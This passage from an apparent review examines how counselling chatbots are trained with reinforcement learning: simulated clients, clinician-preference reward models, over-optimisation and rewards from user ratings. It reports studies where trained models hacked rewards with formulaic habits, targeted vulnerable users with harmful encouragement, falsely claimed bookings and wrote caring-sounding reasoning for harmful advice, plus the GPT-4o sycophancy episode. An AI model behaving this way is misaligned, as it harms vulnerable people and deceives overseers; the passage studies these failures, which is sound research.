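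Errors in the phase bonuses distort the reward far more. If a program wrongly labels 2 per cent of late replies as plans, and each plan earns 200 points, the errors add an average of 4 points per late reply, nearly the value of a genuine statement in favour of change.

A designer could avoid labelling errors during training by taking the labels from the simulator. Yang and colleagues' simulated client selects an action, such as denying or planning, before it generates a reply, so the training program could use that action as the label. Labelling errors would return once the system talked to people, because their replies come without labels. Galland and colleagues' dialogue manager uses the label of the client's last reply to select its next action.

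### One facilitator with four language models

Abulimiti and colleagues tested a similar design with several language models, and the results varied widely. Their system leads a simulated MI group with two participants. At each turn, a neural network that keeps track of earlier turns takes in both participants' recent dialogue acts, a numerical summary of their sentences, the number of turns so far and the current stage of the session. The policy uses the network's output to pick the facilitator's next act, and a language model puts that act into words. The policy learns through soft actor-critic, which raises reward while keeping the policy's choices varied. A separate module scores the outcome of each act to produce the reward. The team's conference poster doesn't give the reward's point values.

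For each language model, the researchers compared the trained policy with the same model alone. The table gives average counts, with the model alone to the left of each arrow and the trained policy to the right. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The last row, calculated from the average counts, shows change talk as a share of change and sustain talk combined.

| What the researchers counted | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Mistral Nemo 12B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
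|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator's reflections | 0.12 → 3.47* | 0.05 → 0.67* | 4.07 → 5.12* | 3.30 → 4.23* |
| Facilitator's questions | 3.82 → 4.87* | 0.65 → 5.05* | 5.38 → 2.75* | 4.90 → 5.68 |
| Participants' change talk | 0.83 → 0.63 | 10.38 → 16.23* | 4.37 → 4.90 | 3.93 → 5.90* |
| Participants' sustain talk | 1.83 → 2.25 | 0.80 → 1.13 | 1.87 → 2.02 | 6.67 → 6.23 |
| Share of change talk | 31% → 22% | 93% → 93% | 70% → 71% | 37% → 49% |

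Under the trained policy, the facilitator used more reflections with all four models. It also relied less on generic invitations to speak and more on planning, encouragement, seeking information and giving solutions. Giving more solutions has drawbacks as well as benefits, since one version of Galland and colleagues' system learned to do nothing else.

The participants changed less consistently. Change talk rose significantly with two of the models, and sustain talk didn't change significantly with any. Outcome studies found that the share of change talk predicts later behaviour, but the amount doesn't. Mistral 7B had the largest gain in the amount, but its share was 93 per cent both before and after training. Only Qwen 3.5 9B clearly improved the share.

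The choice of model made more difference than training did. Before training, the participants produced about 12 times as much change talk with Mistral 7B as with Llama 3.1 8B. If change talk scored 5 points and sustain talk −5, the average session would have scored about 48 with Mistral 7B and −5 with Llama, while the biggest improvement from training would have been about 28 points. After training, change talk was 56 per cent higher with Mistral 7B and slightly lower with Llama, so a team that tried only one of them would have reported a gain or a slight loss depending on which it chose.

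The poster doesn't identify the model that plays the participants. If each model played them as well as wording the facilitator's replies, the table compares four different groups of clients as well as four ways of wording the replies. If one fixed model played them throughout, the facilitator's wording alone made a twelvefold difference, and choosing the right dialogue act matters less than designers of such systems assume. Either way, a gain with one language model is weak evidence that people would respond the same way.

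### Clients that resist

Some researchers have tried to make simulated clients harder to please. In *Beyond Compliance*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched 1,849 Chinese counselling sessions for counsellor remarks likely to provoke the particular client. They then had a language model rewrite the client's next few replies to show resistance, such as avoiding the question or becoming defensive. They trained a small language model to imitate the rewritten clients, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using rewards based on counsellors' judgements of its replies and of the private reasoning it wrote before each one.

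The researchers compared the resulting simulator, ResistClient, with three earlier ones. Each simulator talked with the same automated counsellor, and experts rated how realistic each one was as a client.

| Simulated client | Cooperative replies | Realism (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-Ψ, which has only a profile | 88% | 1.87 |
| AnnaAgent, which adds random emotions | 79% | 1.95 |
| Yang and colleagues' client, set to be unreceptive | 62% | 2.01 |
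| ResistClient | 61% | 2.39 |

ResistClient and Yang and colleagues' client were almost equally uncooperative, but the experts found ResistClient more realistic. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the other client's habit of resisting in the same way. Simply telling a language model to refuse more often may therefore produce a client that is difficult but not realistic. It is also uncertain whether 61 per cent is the right level of cooperation, because most of the resistance in the training data came from a language model's rewriting and only a small group of counsellors judged the results.

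One of the five types of resistance in the training data is "compliant", which presumably means agreeing with the counsellor to avoid engaging. Rewarding change talk also rewards this kind of agreement, so a simulator that models it well would make the reward easier to exploit.

Rewarding a simulator for realism can also backfire. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small language model to predict the next line of everyday conversations. In one version, another language model scored each prediction for how well it matched the meaning and content of the real line. These scores rose steadily during training, but the predictions became wordy and too accommodating. When people had to choose between a prediction and the real line, they never chose this version's predictions, although they chose the untrained model's 36.5 per cent of the time. Training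 the model directly to give the real lines a higher probability raised the figure to 47 per cent, and to almost 50 per cent when the model also learned to reason before answering. At 50 per cent, people would have no overall preference for the real lines.

The result suggests that it is better to build simulated clients from what real clients said than to reward them for pleasing a judge, although the conversations were not therapy. Privacy concerns make real counselling transcripts hard to obtain, and Liu and colleagues note that the published ones tend to leave out difficult behaviour.

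### Training against a client that changes

*Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) trains a counsellor with a fixed simulated client, without scoring each client statement. At each turn, the counsellor, a small Llama 2 model, produces several possible replies. The program simulates up to five more steps of conversation after each reply, and GPT-3.5 scores the result. Training then makes the highest-scoring reply more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. This credits a reply for its later effects, which a reward for the client's next statement can't do.

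After seven rounds, the average score had risen from 3.45 to 3.98. The best version trained without looking ahead reached 3.78, which was not significantly different from 3.98 (p = .08). GPT-3.5 both simulated the patients and scored the sessions, using two questionnaires about satisfaction and the relationship with the therapist. One item gives credit if the therapist "took charge of the conversation", which is an odd thing to reward in MI.

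Baruch and colleagues acknowledge that a counsellor could learn to produce superficial features that the scoring model rewards, which they call a type of reward hacking. They argue that using one model as both client and judge is not the main danger, because any automated judge has this weakness. Human ratings agreed moderately with the judge's. Still, a separate judge would be less likely to share the simulated client's flaws. If GPT-3.5 plays a client who is too easily persuaded, it may also fail to detect this when it scores the session.

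A fixed client also stops being useful once the counsellor has learned to handle it. Long, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, trained the client as well. Their program branches each conversation into several possible coach and client replies, and a language model scores the coach from 1 to 5 on cultivating change talk, softening sustain talk and showing empathy. The coach learns to prefer a reply only if it scores at least as well as the alternative on all three and better on at least one, so a gain in change talk can't make up for a loss of empathy. The client learns the opposite preferences and so favours remarks that lead the coach to do worse.

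In a test against one difficult client, the jointly trained coach kept improving and reached 4.25, while a coach trained with a frozen client levelled off at about 3.1. Averaged over four test clients, the jointly trained coach scored 4.24, compared with 3.99 for GPT-5.5 with the judge's marking scheme in its instructions and 3.73 without it.

Most of that lead comes from the difficult client, which the joint training also produced. With that client, the trained coach was 0.92 ahead of GPT-5.5 with the marking scheme. With the three clients it had not encountered before, its lead averaged only about 0.03, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better with the ambivalent client, the type MI is meant for. The trained coach did make far fewer of the mistakes that MI warns against, such as arguing for change or giving unrequested advice. These appeared in 0.3 per cent of its sentences, compared with 12.5 per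 cent for GPT-5.5.

The same judge scored these tests and provided the training signal. Long and colleagues had an MI practitioner rank pairs of replies without seeing the judge's scores, and the practitioner's rankings agreed strongly with the judge's. This supports the judge's preferences between replies. A separate weakness is that the client is rewarded for making the coach fail, whether or not a person would behave that way. By the eighth round, with an early version of the coach, the client was in an emotional state in 82.5 per cent of its turns. Practice with such a client might prepare a coach for distress, or it might teach the coach to expect distress when people just want to discuss their diet.

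### How people responded to a prompted counsellor

Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, recorded what human participants said to two versions of the same language model, Llama 3 8B. One version had ordinary instructions, and the other, CounselLLM, had instructions and examples based on MI but no reinforcement learning. About two dozen adults who were thinking about eating better, but not planning to start within a month, talked with each version for up to ten minutes. The researchers divided each conversation into thirds and coded the participants' statements.

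With the ordinary version, people spoke against change 11 times in the first third, 19 in the second and 20 in the last. They spoke for change only three times in the second third. With CounselLLM, statements against change fell from 4 in the first third to none in the last, while commitments to change rose from 4 in the second third to 19 in the last. Because each person talked to both versions, differences in motivation between people can't explain the contrast.

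The ordinary version gave long blocks of information and asked few questions, and people's responses grew more resistant as the conversation went on. By contrast, the ordinary simulated smoker committed to change in 89 per cent of its conversations with a counsellor designed to confront it. The two studies differ in topic, counsellor and measure, so they can't show exactly how much more agreeable the simulated client is. But a simulator that responded like Bak and colleagues' participants would have given a learning system a strong incentive to stop lecturing.

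People can be too agreeable as well. Participants shared their screens with the researchers during the conversations, and some may have promised more than they intended because someone was watching. Their stated intention to change their diet immediately rose more after CounselLLM than after the ordinary version (p < .001), but the researchers asked about it right after the conversation and did not measure what participants ate later.

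## Rewards learned from clinicians' preferences

Galland and colleagues set the value of each client act by hand. A designer can instead ask clinicians which of two replies they prefer and train a model to predict their choices. This model, called a reward model, then scores each new reply, and the score serves as the reward. The method suits counselling because clinicians can often recognise a good reply without being able to write a rule for it. Like the reward in *MIThinker*, the score doesn't depend on what the client says next.

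### From comparisons to scores

Suppose a client says, "I want to cut down. I don't think I can, though." A psychologist reads two possible replies and chooses "Part of you is ready, and part of you has doubts" over "You can do it! Start by listing your triggers." The training data consists of thousands of choices like this.

Most reward models turn the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. If r(x, y) is the score of reply y in conversation x, the probability that a clinician prefers reply A to reply B is

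P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and the clinician has a 73 per cent chance of choosing A. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the clinicians' actual choices more probable. The adjustment is larger when the model had given the clinician's choice a lower probability.

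The model predicts which of two replies clinicians will prefer using only the difference between the replies' scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions, so a designer can't tell from a score whether a reply is good enough to send. If both replies in a pair are poor, the less poor one still gets the higher score.

Designers usually train the language model itself on these scores, so it can also learn new phrasings, which Galland and colleagues' system could not.

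*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (Zhang, Eack and Chen, 2025) presents an open set of about 36,000 comparisons between counselling replies. Experts in social work and psychiatry wrote seven principles for a good reply, such as empathy and support for the client's autonomy. GPT-4o then scored replies from 20 language models on each principle, and the team kept pairs whose average scores differed by at least one point out of five. Reward models trained on these pairs picked the better reply about 98 per cent of the time, compared with 58 to 87 per cent for three general-purpose reward models. However, GPT-4o also labelled the test pairs, and the team had removed the close ones, so the 98 per cent mostly measures agreement with GPT-4o on clear cases. Two therapists who checked 200 pairs agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 92 and 85 per cent of them.

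The same study gives an early sign that such training can reward longer replies. A small language model trained directly on the comparisons beat GPT-4o in 73 per cent of contests, with GPT-4o as the judge. When the researchers told the model to keep its replies about as long as GPT-4o's, the figure fell to 49 per cent. A version trained repeatedly on its own replies, ranked by the reward model, won 87 per cent of contests without the length instruction and 77 per cent with it.

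*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, built from 118 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy, each six sessions long. The preferred reply is what the counsellor in the case said. The rejected reply has a subtle fault based on one of 21 bad experiences that therapy clients have reported, such as a therapist who judges them or doesn't listen. Zhou and colleagues found that existing reward models generalised poorly to these conversations. A reward model that does well on general chat may therefore miss the small failures that damage therapy.

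### The over-optimisation curve

A reward model can predict most choices correctly and still be a poor target for training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge enough replies would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true quality of the replies. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores while tracking the gold score.

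The gold score rose, reached a peak and fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained system's replies have moved from the original system's. They studied two ways of optimising. One, called best-of-n, generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. The other is reinforcement learning. The gold score R followed

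R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimisation reduces the gain. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and the gain is gone when d reaches 5.

Reward models that were larger or trained on more data gave better results and a smaller decline. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Penalizing the system for moving away from its original version, a common safeguard, improved the gold score no more than stopping training earlier would have, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

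Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the decline to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the reply with the highest score is often one that the reward model overrates, and the risk grows with the number of replies to choose from. They prove that under best-of-n and similar methods, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction once. A designer who can measure true quality can therefore search for the turning point, but true quality is difficult to measure in counselling.

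More data helps less than a designer might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. If data is the limiting factor, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power. The law fitted their experiments closely, though these also used a large reward model in place of human judges.

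### A direct test in counselling

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in a counselling system. Their Bradley–Terry reward model learned from about 30,000 examples of clinical psychologists' preferences. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an openly available language model that had already had some extra training in clinically appropriate replies, to write the counsellor's next reply. The dialogues came from a private set of 10,000 samples of anonymised conversations with real people.

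Training ran for 200 steps. At each step, the system wrote 16 replies to each of 32 conversations, and the reward model scored all 512. Training then reinforced the replies that scored above the average for their conversation.

Baldo and colleagues also tested the system at intervals on MindEval, a benchmark not used in the reward. Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) developed MindEval with clinical psychologists. A language model plays a patient with a detailed life history, the system under test plays the clinician, and another language model rates the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five scales: clinical competence, professional conduct, understanding of the patient, the therapeutic relationship, and faults typical of AI, such as wordy or formulaic replies. All 12 language models that Pombal and colleagues tested averaged below 4. Baldo and colleagues used 50 simulated patients and ten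 turns per conversation.

The table compares training on the reward model alone with training that also used penalties, a remedy described below.

| Training | Best MindEval score | MindEval average, steps 150–200 | MindEval at step 200 | Reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Reward model and penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |

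With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. About half of the decline came from the scale for faults typical of AI, which fell from 3.29 at the peak to an average of 2.52 over the last 50 steps. The other four scales fell by between 0.12 and 0.25. The system had therefore become more formulaic and somewhat worse at understanding patients and building a relationship with them.

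### The habits that spread

The share of the system's replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none at the start of training to about 60 per cent by the end. In a parallel experiment on short stories, which used a reward model trained on readers' preferences, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

Opening a single reply with "Okay" is harmless, and a psychologist comparing two replies has no reason to mark it down. But if the reward model scores this opening even slightly higher, training reinforces it across conversations. The psychologists had no chance to object to a counsellor who begins most replies this way, because they only compared individual replies.

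Other habits matter more clinically. Baldo and colleagues identified the earliest of these, crediting clients with insights they hadn't voiced, at step 5 of the run with penalties. The reply tells a client what he is "onto", or presents his experience as progress, before he has said anything of the kind. A psychologist reading the transcript may find such a counsellor perceptive, even though the client has worked out nothing for himself.

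The system also asked several questions at once, gave unrequested explanations of how a technique affects the nervous system, and turned to future plans while the client was still talking about the present. Some replies combined several of these. One client said irritation had "kinda" taken over before they could pause. The system trained on the reward model alone credited the client with noticing "exactly" what the triggers were, then offered three techniques for that morning's brunch. The system trained with penalties asked what the client had done, said or felt as the irritation built up.

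In another example, a client mentioned meeting his wife after her dental appointment and having ice cream with her. The system trained on the reward model alone responded as if this was how the couple first met, asking, "What was she like on that first date?" The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the difference, so they don't show how common such misreadings were.

After training on the reward model alone, over 90 per cent of replies showed at least one of the 20 habits on the researchers' list. The average reply showed more than four, almost three times as many as at the start of training. With penalties added, the average was below two.

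These counts need some caution because a language model decided what belonged on the list. Two entries penalise lengthy restatements of what the client said, but reflecting a client's words is a core skill in motivational interviewing. Another penalises remarks such as "tell me if this misses the mark", which a supervisor might welcome as a sign of humility. The comparison also favours the system trained with penalties, because it was trained against the same list and automated judge. The MindEval scores are better evidence that the penalties helped.

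### Penalties written during training

The remedy, which Baldo and colleagues call Dynalize, adds penalties as the faults appear. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for bad habits among those that scored above their group's average. If it finds the same habit in replies to at least two different conversations, it writes a short description. A further check discards descriptions that overlap with existing ones. A smaller language model then checks every new reply against the list, and the reward becomes

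r = r_RM − λΣhⱼ

Here r_RM is the reward model's score, hⱼ is 1 if the reply shows habit j and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of each penalty, which the researchers set at 0.5. A reply that scores 1.4 but shows four habits gets 1.4 − 4 × 0.5 = −0.6, so training now favours a plainer reply that scores 0.9 and shows none. The program removes a penalty once none of the sampled replies triggers it.

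With penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The fairest comparison is with training on the reward model alone and stopping at the best point, which would have scored 3.69. The penalties improved on that score by 0.23 points at their peak and 0.11 at the end. They also made the choice of stopping point less important, which helps because finding the best one requires a trustworthy outside measure.

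The improvement only slightly lowered the psychologists' predicted preference for the system's replies. Over the last 50 steps, the average reward-model score was 0.92 with penalties and 1.00 without. If these are the raw scores, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that psychologists would prefer the replies trained without penalties 52 per cent of the time. The habits had therefore spread through most of the system's replies for an advantage that psychologists would hardly have noticed.

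Dynalize can only penalise a habit after it appears. Replies opening with "Okay" became more common with it too, until a penalty explicitly covered them. The method would never penalise a habit that the language model rates as good counselling, or harm that isn't visible in the text of a reply. The score still fell from 3.92 to 3.80, so the penalties slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

### Longer conversations and more comparisons

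Baldo and colleagues also tested whether longer conversations would solve the problem, in case it came from judging single replies. The system wrote up to four replies to a simulated client and was rewarded for their average score, so the reward model had earlier replies as input and could detect repetition, such as several replies in a row beginning with "Okay". The MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The system still asked several questions at once and offered menus of options, and the list of penalties from this run also included unearned praise and routine closing questions. Although the reward model now had the earlier replies, it had been trained on psychologists' choices between replies, which may have contained little evidence about how repetition should affect the score.

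The researchers also tried to repair the reward model. They collected about 15,000 new pairs of replies, each pair responding to the same conversation, with one high-scoring reply that showed none of the habits and another that showed at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 examples, trained a new reward model and started again. MindEval scores still rose and fell. Most of the faults were different this time, and they included closing a conversation with a single word such as "Night." After learning to mark down padded replies, the new reward model seems to have overrated some very short ones.

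Under the law that Aouad and colleagues propose, going from 30,000 comparisons to 45,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about 2 per cent. The law assumes that designers choose pairs without knowing which replies are good. The added pairs targeted known faults, so one might have expected them to help more. But language models had identified those faults and the old reward model had helped select the good replies, so the added pairs contained no new judgements from psychologists.

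The usual accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the old reward model predicted 78.48 per cent of test preferences correctly and the new one 78.61 per cent. The test measures accuracy only on the replies in the test set, so it misses the unusual replies that training later produces.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train the reward model to discard features that don't help predict preferences. They then penalise replies whose internal representations in that model lie unusually far from those of the original system's replies. In their experiments, replies that exploited the reward were outliers. This method needs no written list of faults, but it is unclear whether it would detect a habit as mild as opening with "Okay".

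### How much weight MindEval can bear

The finding that counselling got worse depends on MindEval, in which language models play the patient and rate the conversation. The study and the benchmark share three authors, António Farinhas, Nuno Guerreiro and Ricardo Rei, who all work at Sword Health, a health company, so its staff helped design both the remedy and the test used to support it. The training conversations and psychologists' preferences are private, so outsiders can't repeat the counselling experiment exactly.

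Pombal and colleagues checked their automated judge against four psychologists, who rated conversations in which three systems each talked to the same simulated patients. Pairs of psychologists agreed on which of two systems had done better 53 to 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The judge agreed with individual psychologists 56 to 77 per cent of the time. It was therefore about as reliable as another psychologist, but that is a modest standard because some psychologists agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance.

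That check used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. To save money, Baldo and colleagues had GLM 5.2 rate the systems' conversations, although it also played the patients and wrote the penalties. If GLM 5.2 tends to rate stacked questions poorly, it will penalise them in training and then give better ratings to a system that has stopped asking them. The researchers had two other language models rate the same conversations. Both models' ratings showed the same early peak and decline for the system trained with the reward model alone, and both put the system with penalties further ahead at the end than GLM 5.2 had. The result is therefore unlikely to come from one judge's bias, although all three judges may share biases that psychologists don't.

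Using new judges would not make MindEval's simulated patients more realistic. Psychologists who read the conversations noticed that the patients shared information too openly and accepted suggestions right away. A real client faced with three questions and a lecture might stop replying, so the benchmark could understate the damage such a response does. The benchmark also leaves out patients in immediate danger, because the language models either gave uniformly safe answers or refused to take part.

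Each result also comes from a single training run, so some of the difference could be due to chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the decline itself, because a similar decline appeared in the longer conversations and with the retrained reward model. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is only a proxy for patients' outcomes, so these results don't show whether clients would have been better off with either system.

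### When clinicians disagree

Training a reward model also requires clinicians to agree reasonably well on what a good reply is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies that language models had written to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute joint practice session, they scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential for harm.

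The raters agreed poorly on every quality. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. Ratings differed most for replies about psychosis, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, where a mistake could do the most harm, and least for replies about ADHD.

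In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their ratings. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone and passed most replies that couldn't. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, so a safe but cold reply counted as a failure. The third stressed cultural context and wanted the system to state that it was an AI and not a professional. The third gave 92 per cent of replies a 2 for respecting the limits of an AI's role, including 96 per cent of the replies that the first scored 4 on that quality, and averaging those scores to 3 would represent neither opinion.

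Jafari and colleagues doubt that more practice would help the psychiatrists agree, because one of them would have to give up a defensible view of good care. Three raters, all trained in the United States, are too few to show how common such disagreement is. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so we don't know how consistent their own ratings would be.

Clinicians appear to agree much more when they compare replies than when they score them. The two therapists who checked Zhang and colleagues' pairs agreed on 87 per cent of them, and the three practitioners who checked Zhou and colleagues' pairs were unanimous on 84 per cent. This is partly because differences in strictness cancel out when clinicians compare two replies. A psychiatrist who scores two replies 2 and 3 can make the same choice as a colleague who scores them 4 and 5.

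The pairs were also easier to rank, because one team had dropped the close ones and the other had put deliberate faults in the rejected replies. Reinforcement learning uses the reward model on much harder comparisons. In Baldo and colleagues' study, it had to rank 16 replies by the same system to the same message, and many of them were probably very similar. Clinicians' preferences are likely to be weakest on such replies, and small biases in the reward model can decide which one ranks highest.

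Bradley–Terry scores also hide disagreement among clinicians. Suppose three-quarters of clinicians would answer a suicidal client by urging a call to a crisis line, and the rest would first ask more about how the client feels. The formula gives the crisis-line reply a score about 1.1 points higher. The gap would be the same if every clinician found the choice difficult and picked that reply three times in four. A system trained to raise its score then learns to give the majority's reply almost every time, so the minority's approach can disappear even for clients it would suit better.

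Jafari and colleagues recommend that raters state their clinical outlook before they start and that developers keep the ratings separate by outlook. They also recommend that the system act more cautiously or involve a person when raters strongly disagree. These steps would preserve information that averaging loses, but someone would still have to decide which outlook the system should follow with a particular client.

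Even when clinicians all agree on a rating, they can't see the reply's later effects. One of the psychiatrists pointed out that telling someone they are doing fine might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. A reward model trained on clinicians' first impressions would give that reply a high score.

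## Rewards taken from clients' approval, mood or continued use

Clients can't see a reply's later effects any better than clinicians can, but they will rate replies for free, whereas developers have to pay psychologists to compare them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that companies have a commercial reason to train on such ratings, because doing so can make people use a product more. Other designs estimate a client's mood from their face or reward continued use directly. DeepSAGE rewards self-disclosure, which is a related attempt to measure engagement.

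### Why a pleasing reply can do harm

A woman with obsessive–compulsive disorder might fear catching a disease from door handles. Avoiding them relieves her anxiety, and so does hearing that she is safe. But the relief keeps the fear going because she never finds out that nothing happens when she touches one. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* applies this reasoning to chatbots, arguing that a soothing or agreeable reply can accommodate the fear, whereas a skilled clinician would arrange experiences that contradict it. The argument is based on clinical theory, not an experiment.

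Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people too readily, can be a problem even when no phobia is involved. *Fatal deception*, an article on chatbots and vulnerable people, describes therapy as a balance between validating a patient's emotions and challenging distorted thinking. Clients probably enjoy validation more, so a system trained on their ratings may learn not to challenge them.

Rewarding continued use creates a further conflict, because a client who recovers may stop using the service. Suppose a system earns one point for each day that a client opens it. It earns 56 points if the woman uses it daily for eight weeks, recovers and leaves, but 365 if she comes back every evening for a year for reassurance that she hasn't caught anything.

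Suppose she is having exposure therapy, in which she practises touching door handles without washing her hands afterwards. After three sessions, she tells a chatbot that they leave her shaking and she is thinking of stopping. Reply A is "You know your own limits. If it makes you feel this bad, stopping is the right choice." Reply B is "That sounds exhausting. What was the hardest part? Before you decide, could you ask your therapist about smaller steps?" In the invented figures below, she has a 60 per cent chance of being better in three months if she continues the treatment and a 20 per cent chance if she stops.

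| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a thumbs-up | 80% | 50% |
| Chance that she continues treatment | 30% | 60% |
| Chance that she is better in three months | 32% | 44% |

A reward for thumbs-up ratings favours reply A, although reply B gives her the better chance of recovery. If, for example, the treatment didn't suit her, stopping might be better and the last row could favour reply A. She might be just as likely to approve of reply A in both cases, so her approval doesn't help the system tell the two cases apart.

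### Training on simulated clients' ratings

Williams and colleagues tested what a language model learns from this kind of reward, starting with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training. In their "therapy-talk" setting, a client describes a problem in one of 12 areas, including drinking, smoking, gambling, theft and violence, and the model replies once. Another language model wrote each client's message and background notes on the client's history, habits of thought and character. The model being trained also received the notes, much as a commercial chatbot might remember earlier conversations.

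A second copy of Llama played the client and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, then repeated the process with new replies.

In the first version, every simulated client gave high ratings to replies that supported a harmful wish. Within a few rounds, a model that had almost always behaved well was encouraging drug use, theft and violence, and sometimes explaining how to carry them out. This shows how quickly ratings can override safety training, but the researchers had instructed the simulated clients to like such replies. They acknowledge that many real clients would prefer a difficult truth.

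Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of client. Most had notes suggesting that they were independent and made their own decisions. The rest, termed "gameable", rewarded harmful encouragement and had notes suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of clients were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else suitable advice. The result held even when the notes did not openly describe these clients as gullible.

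An example with invented ratings shows why training favours this behaviour. Suppose most clients rate honest advice 8 and harmful encouragement 2, while the 2 per cent whose ratings can be gamed give honest advice 4 and harmful encouragement 9.

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the gameable 2 per cent | 8.02 |

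Targeting the vulnerable clients gives the highest average, but only by a tenth of a point. A developer watching the average would see a slight improvement while every vulnerable client was getting harmful replies. Rewards based on clinicians' preferences carry less of this risk, because the model usually has no information about the clinician who will judge its reply and so can't tailor the reply to that person.

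### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing general safety examples into each round of training. These examples did little to reduce the harm in therapy-talk, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the data.

The researchers then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was consistently best. In therapy-talk, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model being trained still learned harmful replies from the borderline cases that got through.

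Filtering also had a side effect in another setting, where the model was supposed to book tickets but the booking tool always failed. Simulated customers gave low ratings when they heard about the failure, so the model learned to claim it had made the booking. With filtering, it stopped lying but learned to talk customers out of booking, which is harder to detect. In therapy, a filter that blocks open encouragement to quit treatment might similarly fail to stop a system from raising small doubts about the treatment.

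Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. When 2 per cent of the therapy-talk clients were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples improved scores on these tests without making the model much safer in therapy-talk. To find the harm, a tester would have to examine conversations with the kind of client the model had learned to target.

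The model's written reasoning was also an unreliable check. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason privately before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the client, so a supervisor who read only the reasoning might have found it caring.

Williams and colleagues used no human clients in the experiment, citing cost and ethics. They argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real people would give such ratings. They found similar harm in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. Their trials with conversations of up to ten steps were too unstable to show much, so the experiment does not establish what a system would learn if it were rewarded for a client's return week after week.

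Later research supports the idea that people's preferences reward agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews work showing that the comparisons used to train language models already favour replies that protect a person's self-image. In one study it covers, 11 models protected the user's self-image more often than humans did, by 45 percentage points on average. They affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48 per cent of cases. The review also describes a mathematical demonstration that training on a learned reward can amplify biases in the preference data. None of this shows that a deployed system has learned to single out vulnerable people, but a milder version of the problem, a general increase in agreement, had already reached the public in 2025.

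### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

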